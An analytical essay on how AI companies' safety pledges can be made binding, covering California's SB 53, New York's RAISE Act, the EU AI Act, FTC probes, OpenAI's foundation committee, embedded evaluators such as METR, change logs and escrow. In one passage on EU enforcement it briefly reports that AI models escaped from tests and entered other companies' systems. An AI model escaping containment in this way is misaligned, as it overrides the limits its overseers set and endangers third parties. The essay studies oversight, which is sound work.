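Good records help people explain a lapse afterwards, but they do little to prevent one. A company can make a promise sincerely and still break it, because keeping it often starts to hurt the company only after the company has received credit for making it. Economists call this the problem of *credible commitment*, and they studied it decades before any company promised to pause an AI model.

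### Promises that become expensive to keep

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by giving up some of their freedom. An army that burns the bridge behind it makes its threat to fight believable, because it can no longer retreat. The same is true of promises. Schelling observed that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits, since few people would do business with a firm that could break its contracts without penalty.

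Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a well-meaning government has this problem. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams there. If people build houses anyway, the government's best choice is to protect them. People expect this, so they build. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, because the policy that was best when the government announced it is no longer best once the houses are built.

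Anthropic's pledge to pause had the same structure. It was easy for the company to keep in 2023, but by 2026 keeping it might have meant going years without a more powerful model.

A rough formula shows what an outside arrangement can change. A company that considered only its own interests would keep a promise when

$$C < p \times L$$

Here *C* is the cost of keeping the promise when it falls due, *p* is the chance that somebody detects a breach and acts on it, and *L* is what the company would then lose. Laws mainly raise *L*, and outside assessors raise *p*. Setting money aside in advance lowers *C*, because the company has already spent it. The formula doesn't cover a company that rewrites its promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did, so some arrangements have to govern rewriting.

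### State and European law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most direct attempt to give company promises legal force. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, wanted to make voluntary safety commitments legally enforceable. Each large developer must write and follow its own frontier safety framework. According to Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing powerful new models, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and confidentially disclose summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally.

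These duties work best against quiet abandonment and, where the framework is specific, against delivery failure. They protect less against withdrawal, because a company can change its framework if it publishes a justification.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher calls this too little to deter a company like Anthropic, whose revenue was then reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A breach would also bring bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits from investors.

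New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them. It has a shorter deadline for reporting an incident (72 hours) and a higher maximum penalty ($3 million for repeated violations), though a company of Anthropic's size still brings in that much revenue in under an hour and a half.

The European Union's AI Act has much larger penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect the most widely used kinds of AI model, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). A company with $20 billion of turnover could be fined up to $600 million, about eleven days' turnover. The Act also requires developers of the most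 advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, regardless of what they have promised. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, so a developer that refuses to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, must still obey the Act.

Enforcement has barely begun. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. In Europe, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after their models escaped from tests and entered other companies' systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, a company could avoid the largest fines for conduct at the stage of development where the summer's incidents happened.

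Laws can also lose political support. Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws while proposing no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. But Congress would have to pass a law to override them in public, which is slower and more visible than a company editing its own policy.

### Anthropic's two documents

The Midas Project complains that Anthropic responded to SB 53, a law about keeping promises, by writing a second, weaker set of promises, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher adds that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it was so easy to follow.

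Anthropic says the compliance framework covers the state's requirements, while the voluntary policy reflects what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even when that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. The Responsible Scaling Policy adds that keeping the two documents separate is also meant to keep the voluntary policy focused on the most important measures instead of expanding it to cover every legal obligation.

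The documents support part of this explanation. Anthropic says the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations. The compliance framework can fairly be called "thinner" in its obligations, but it covers some risks that the voluntary policy now leaves out.

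The Midas Project is still right that a company that leaves its strongest promises out of the document it files for legal purposes can argue that breaking them is not illegal. But putting the pause pledge in that document would not necessarily have saved it. California's law would have required Anthropic to publish a justification within thirty days of dropping the pledge, and Anthropic published a long one anyway. The law would have made a difference only if Anthropic had reached a danger threshold and continued training while the pledge was still in force.

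### Consumer protection and OpenAI's charity

Older laws apply to promises that companies leave out of their compliance documents. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive. A company that advertised a safety test it did not run could face the same charge, even if no law required the test.

CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, but Anthropic has said the investigation could be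 costly and lead to changes in how it designs its models. States are using similar laws. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

The FTC can usually fine a company only for violating an order the agency has already obtained against it. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had misled users about privacy, and it paid $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating that settlement. Vague wording also protects companies, since it is hard to prove that a company deceived anyone by writing that it "may" run a test.

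OpenAI also made commitments to two state attorneys general, who supervise charities. Because OpenAI began as a non-profit, it needed their agreement to restructure its business in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a company that can pursue a social purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. A committee of the foundation's board can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI also agreed to notify Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

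These terms guard against withdrawal because OpenAI cannot cancel them alone, whereas it could withdraw a commitment made in a blog post. Their weakness is that most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring, and a committee of people who help run the company may be slow to stop it. The committee's chair, at least, could not be a director of the company.

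### Evaluators inside the companies

A law or a board can enforce a promise only if somebody notices that the company has broken it. Outside laboratories used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Outside testers also need to know how a company monitors its models and responds to alarms, and they can't learn that by questioning the model.

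In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. The two companies then set up quite different arrangements.

Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

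A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Two of the four organisations published detailed terms, which the table compares with METR's terms at Anthropic.

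| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like", with internal tools | Selected models and records, and approved staff | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests |
| What the company can remove | Some sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
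| Further limit | None comparable announced | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what employees say | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. In return, Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and the full, unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can stop a release but may choose not to.

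In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessment groups seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

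Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord that OpenAI signed in September, and he welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do. But the programme does not meet Altman's promise of employee-like access, which OpenAI did not mention when it announced the programme. Measured against that promise, this is a delivery failure so far. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027, which could partly make up for the shortfall, but they have not settled the details. The pilots will expire unless OpenAI renews them.

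### What METR could publish

METR had worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks when it published two reports on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held roughly fifteen interviews, and METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

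METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of the arrangement. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is believable because METR was studying how Anthropic speeds up its research. The redactions still leave readers having to trust METR's judgement, just as they previously had to trust Anthropic's. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the redactions mattered.

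The second report provides better evidence that outside assessors can affect what a company admits. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level that would trigger its threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which gave a central estimate slightly below two and said it was plausible that the company had already passed that figure. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

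Five days after METR published this, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. The review may have prompted the declaration, but so could the legal pressures of the company's planned share sale.

In May, before it had a team inside Anthropic, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR thought Anthropic's survey of how staff used its model had too small a sample and gave little information about the overall risk. So a company can invite a critic in and still be criticised, which is some reassurance about METR's independence.

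SE Gyges (2026) doubts that this is enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a blog post written a month before Anthropic announced its terms, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Under the standards for financial auditors, some METR staff might have to withdraw from the work.

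The point about authority is the most serious. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors after a bad report. METR cannot force Anthropic to let it stay, though it can embarrass Anthropic by publishing the fact that it lost its access, which gives Anthropic a reason not to end the access early.

Assessors can also make their assessments harder for a company to avoid. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and plans to repeat the assessments on a regular schedule, so a company can't escape testing by calling a new model an update, as the Midas Project suspects Google of doing with Deep Think. However, METR needed the companies' approval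 to publish any of their private information.

Delay can also weaken a report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives developers time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. That makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use. But when an assessor finds that a company has broken a commitment, a long delay mostly protects the company, and the report may come out after the release it could have stopped.

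### Public logs of changes

A commitment can also lapse when a company quietly rewrites it, and public logs help address this. The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard records such changes, and METR's list of policy versions serves the same purpose. Outsiders can maintain these logs without the company's permission, so a company cannot end the checking by withdrawing access.

The logs would be more useful if companies gave every commitment a permanent number, as legislators number the sections of a law. Zhu had to use language models to find 392 changes in eight revisions. With numbered commitments, a reader could immediately see when one had been removed. But a log records only changes to the text, so it would miss a company that keeps a promise in writing and stops acting on it.

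### Notice, owners and dissent

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone would notice departures, and institutions that made the rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested Congress could pass economic rules that took effect only after a two-year delay. AI models change too quickly for a delay that long, but a company could promise to publish any weakening of its framework, with reasons, 60 days before it takes effect. California allows a company to publish its reasons up to 30 days after a change, which is too late for anyone to object before the company acts.

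A notice period would have let people who relied on Anthropic's pledge respond while it was still in force, though the notice probably would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping it. Anthropic could easily have given notice, since employees had been discussing something like version 3.0 for about a year.

A commitment also needs a named person who has to explain why if the company doesn't keep it. At Anthropic this is the Responsible Scaling Officer, and staff can also report possible violations anonymously. The experience of OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests that naming someone is not enough. That person would have more bargaining power with the authority to stop a release, or with a guaranteed budget.

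Board control mainly prevents a single executive from dropping a safeguard. It cannot prevent a withdrawal that the directors support. Anthropic's board, for example, approved the policy that removed the pledge to pause. Most policies also let directors avoid responsibility by doing nothing. Williams and Freund suggested a rule for the most capable models that would require directors to sign off on a risky release before it happens.

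All of these arrangements depend on staff being willing to report problems. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he considered talking to METR part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

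Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share. A company can legitimately dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to a respected evaluator, but it could also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext. OpenAI could reduce the doubt by letting the foundation's safety committee, or another body that the researchers accept, review the investigation and publish its conclusion.

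Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. Five weeks later OpenAI introduced assessors who can speak freely only to approved staff, and any employee thinking of approaching one would remember what had happened to Korbak. California's law protects whistleblowers who report violations of the law, or specific and substantial dangers to the public from catastrophic risk, but only when they report to government authorities or certain people within the company, not to a private evaluator like METR. An explicit right to talk to approved evaluators would close that gap.

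### Money and deadlines

Promised resources are easier to protect if they leave the sponsor's control early. OpenAI could have bought four years of computing capacity from an outside cloud provider in the Superalignment team's name, instead of deciding the team's share every quarter. It would still have needed rules on who counted as part of the team, because otherwise managers could have reassigned the researchers and kept the capacity.

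Williams and Freund suggested a milder version for Anthropic, a guaranteed minimum of staff or investment. Such a *ring-fenced* budget protects against the gradual loss of resources that causes delivery failure, but only if somebody publishes the figures. A company can also easily evade it by moving existing safety work into the protected budget, much as OpenAI broadened its 20 per cent promise.

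An endowment protects a safeguard from changes of sponsor more completely, because it pays for the work from investment income. However, an outside laboratory that costs $20 million a year would need an endowment of $500 million, assuming it spends 4 per cent of the endowment each year. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If all of that were invested permanently, it would provide under $3 million a year at the same rate, so METR will presumably need to keep raising money.

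A cheaper way to survive the loss of a sponsor, the danger that ended several malaria programmes, is to have more than one. Take the earlier example of a safeguard with a 70 per cent chance each year of keeping its support, which leaves a 24 per cent chance that it is still running after four years. With two independent sponsors, either of which could keep the safeguard going alone, the chance rises to 42 per cent:

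$$1 - (1 - 0.24)^2 \approx 0.42$$

If the organisation also replaced a departed sponsor by the end of each year, the chance would be 69 per cent. The sponsors have to be independent, though, and two executives who answer to the same chief executive may lose interest at the same time.

*Escrow* raises what a company loses by breaking its promise. The company deposits money with a trustee and gets it back only if it keeps the promise. US coal companies have to post a bond before they start mining, to pay for restoring the land afterwards. The main way around this was "self-bonding", which let large companies use their own finances as the guarantee. Three of the biggest, Alpha, Arch and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, when regulators were relying on those guarantees for part of the cleanup. An AI company's escrow would therefore have to be cash held by a third party. It would also need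 a condition that a trustee could judge, such as 18 days of outside testing for each release, because a trustee could hardly decide whether a catastrophic risk was "acceptable".

Whether a renewal date keeps a commitment in force depends largely on what happens if nobody acts. The 2024 election accord ended by default, so no signatory had to explain why it was stopping. A company could instead promise that a safeguard continues after its review date unless the board votes publicly to end it. The company could still drop a safeguard that had become useless, but the safeguard wouldn't lapse through neglect.

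### Binding companies too early

The main objection to these arrangements is that nobody yet knows which safeguards work, so binding a company now may lock in a bad one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verification and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may show only that a company trained its model to do well on them. Williams and Freund also think the industry should not settle on one approach too soon.

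The history of the frameworks is a reason not to write specific thresholds into law. If a law had fixed one of Anthropic's early thresholds for automated research, it would have required companies to use a measure that Anthropic later replaced.

Stricter enforcement may also discourage companies from promising anything. California punishes a company for breaking its own framework, so a company can reduce its legal risk by putting very little in the framework. Anthropic's compliance document is consistent with this, although one document cannot show how strong the effect is. The FTC's investigation could have a similar effect, because companies can avoid making misleading safety claims by making none.

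Legislators can make promising little less advantageous by setting a minimum that applies whatever a company has promised, as the EU has tried to do. Careful companies then do not have to act alone. The danger of locking in bad safeguards is a reason to bind companies to procedures before particular methods. Advance notice, a right for evaluators to publish, and a public measure of how much of what was promised has been delivered would all remain useful if a better test replaced the current one.

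Someone still has to decide what the better test is. Dean Ball, a critic of prescriptive AI regulation whom Gallagher cites, thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to write good standards and that technologists should take the lead. Gallagher accepts that politicians should not write the technical details but doesn't want the companies to write them either. Her model is American accounting, where an expert non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, sets the rules under a federal regulator. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for governments to set the required outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

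Such a body could revise a safeguard in response to new evidence, but companies could not revise it themselves just because its cost had changed. The body could still give in to pressure. In 1993 the accounting board proposed that companies count employees' stock options as an expense, which would have reduced many technology firms' reported profits. The companies objected, the Senate voted 88 to 9 against the idea, and the board backed down. It did not impose the rule until 2004, after the Enron scandal had made it politically easier to do so.
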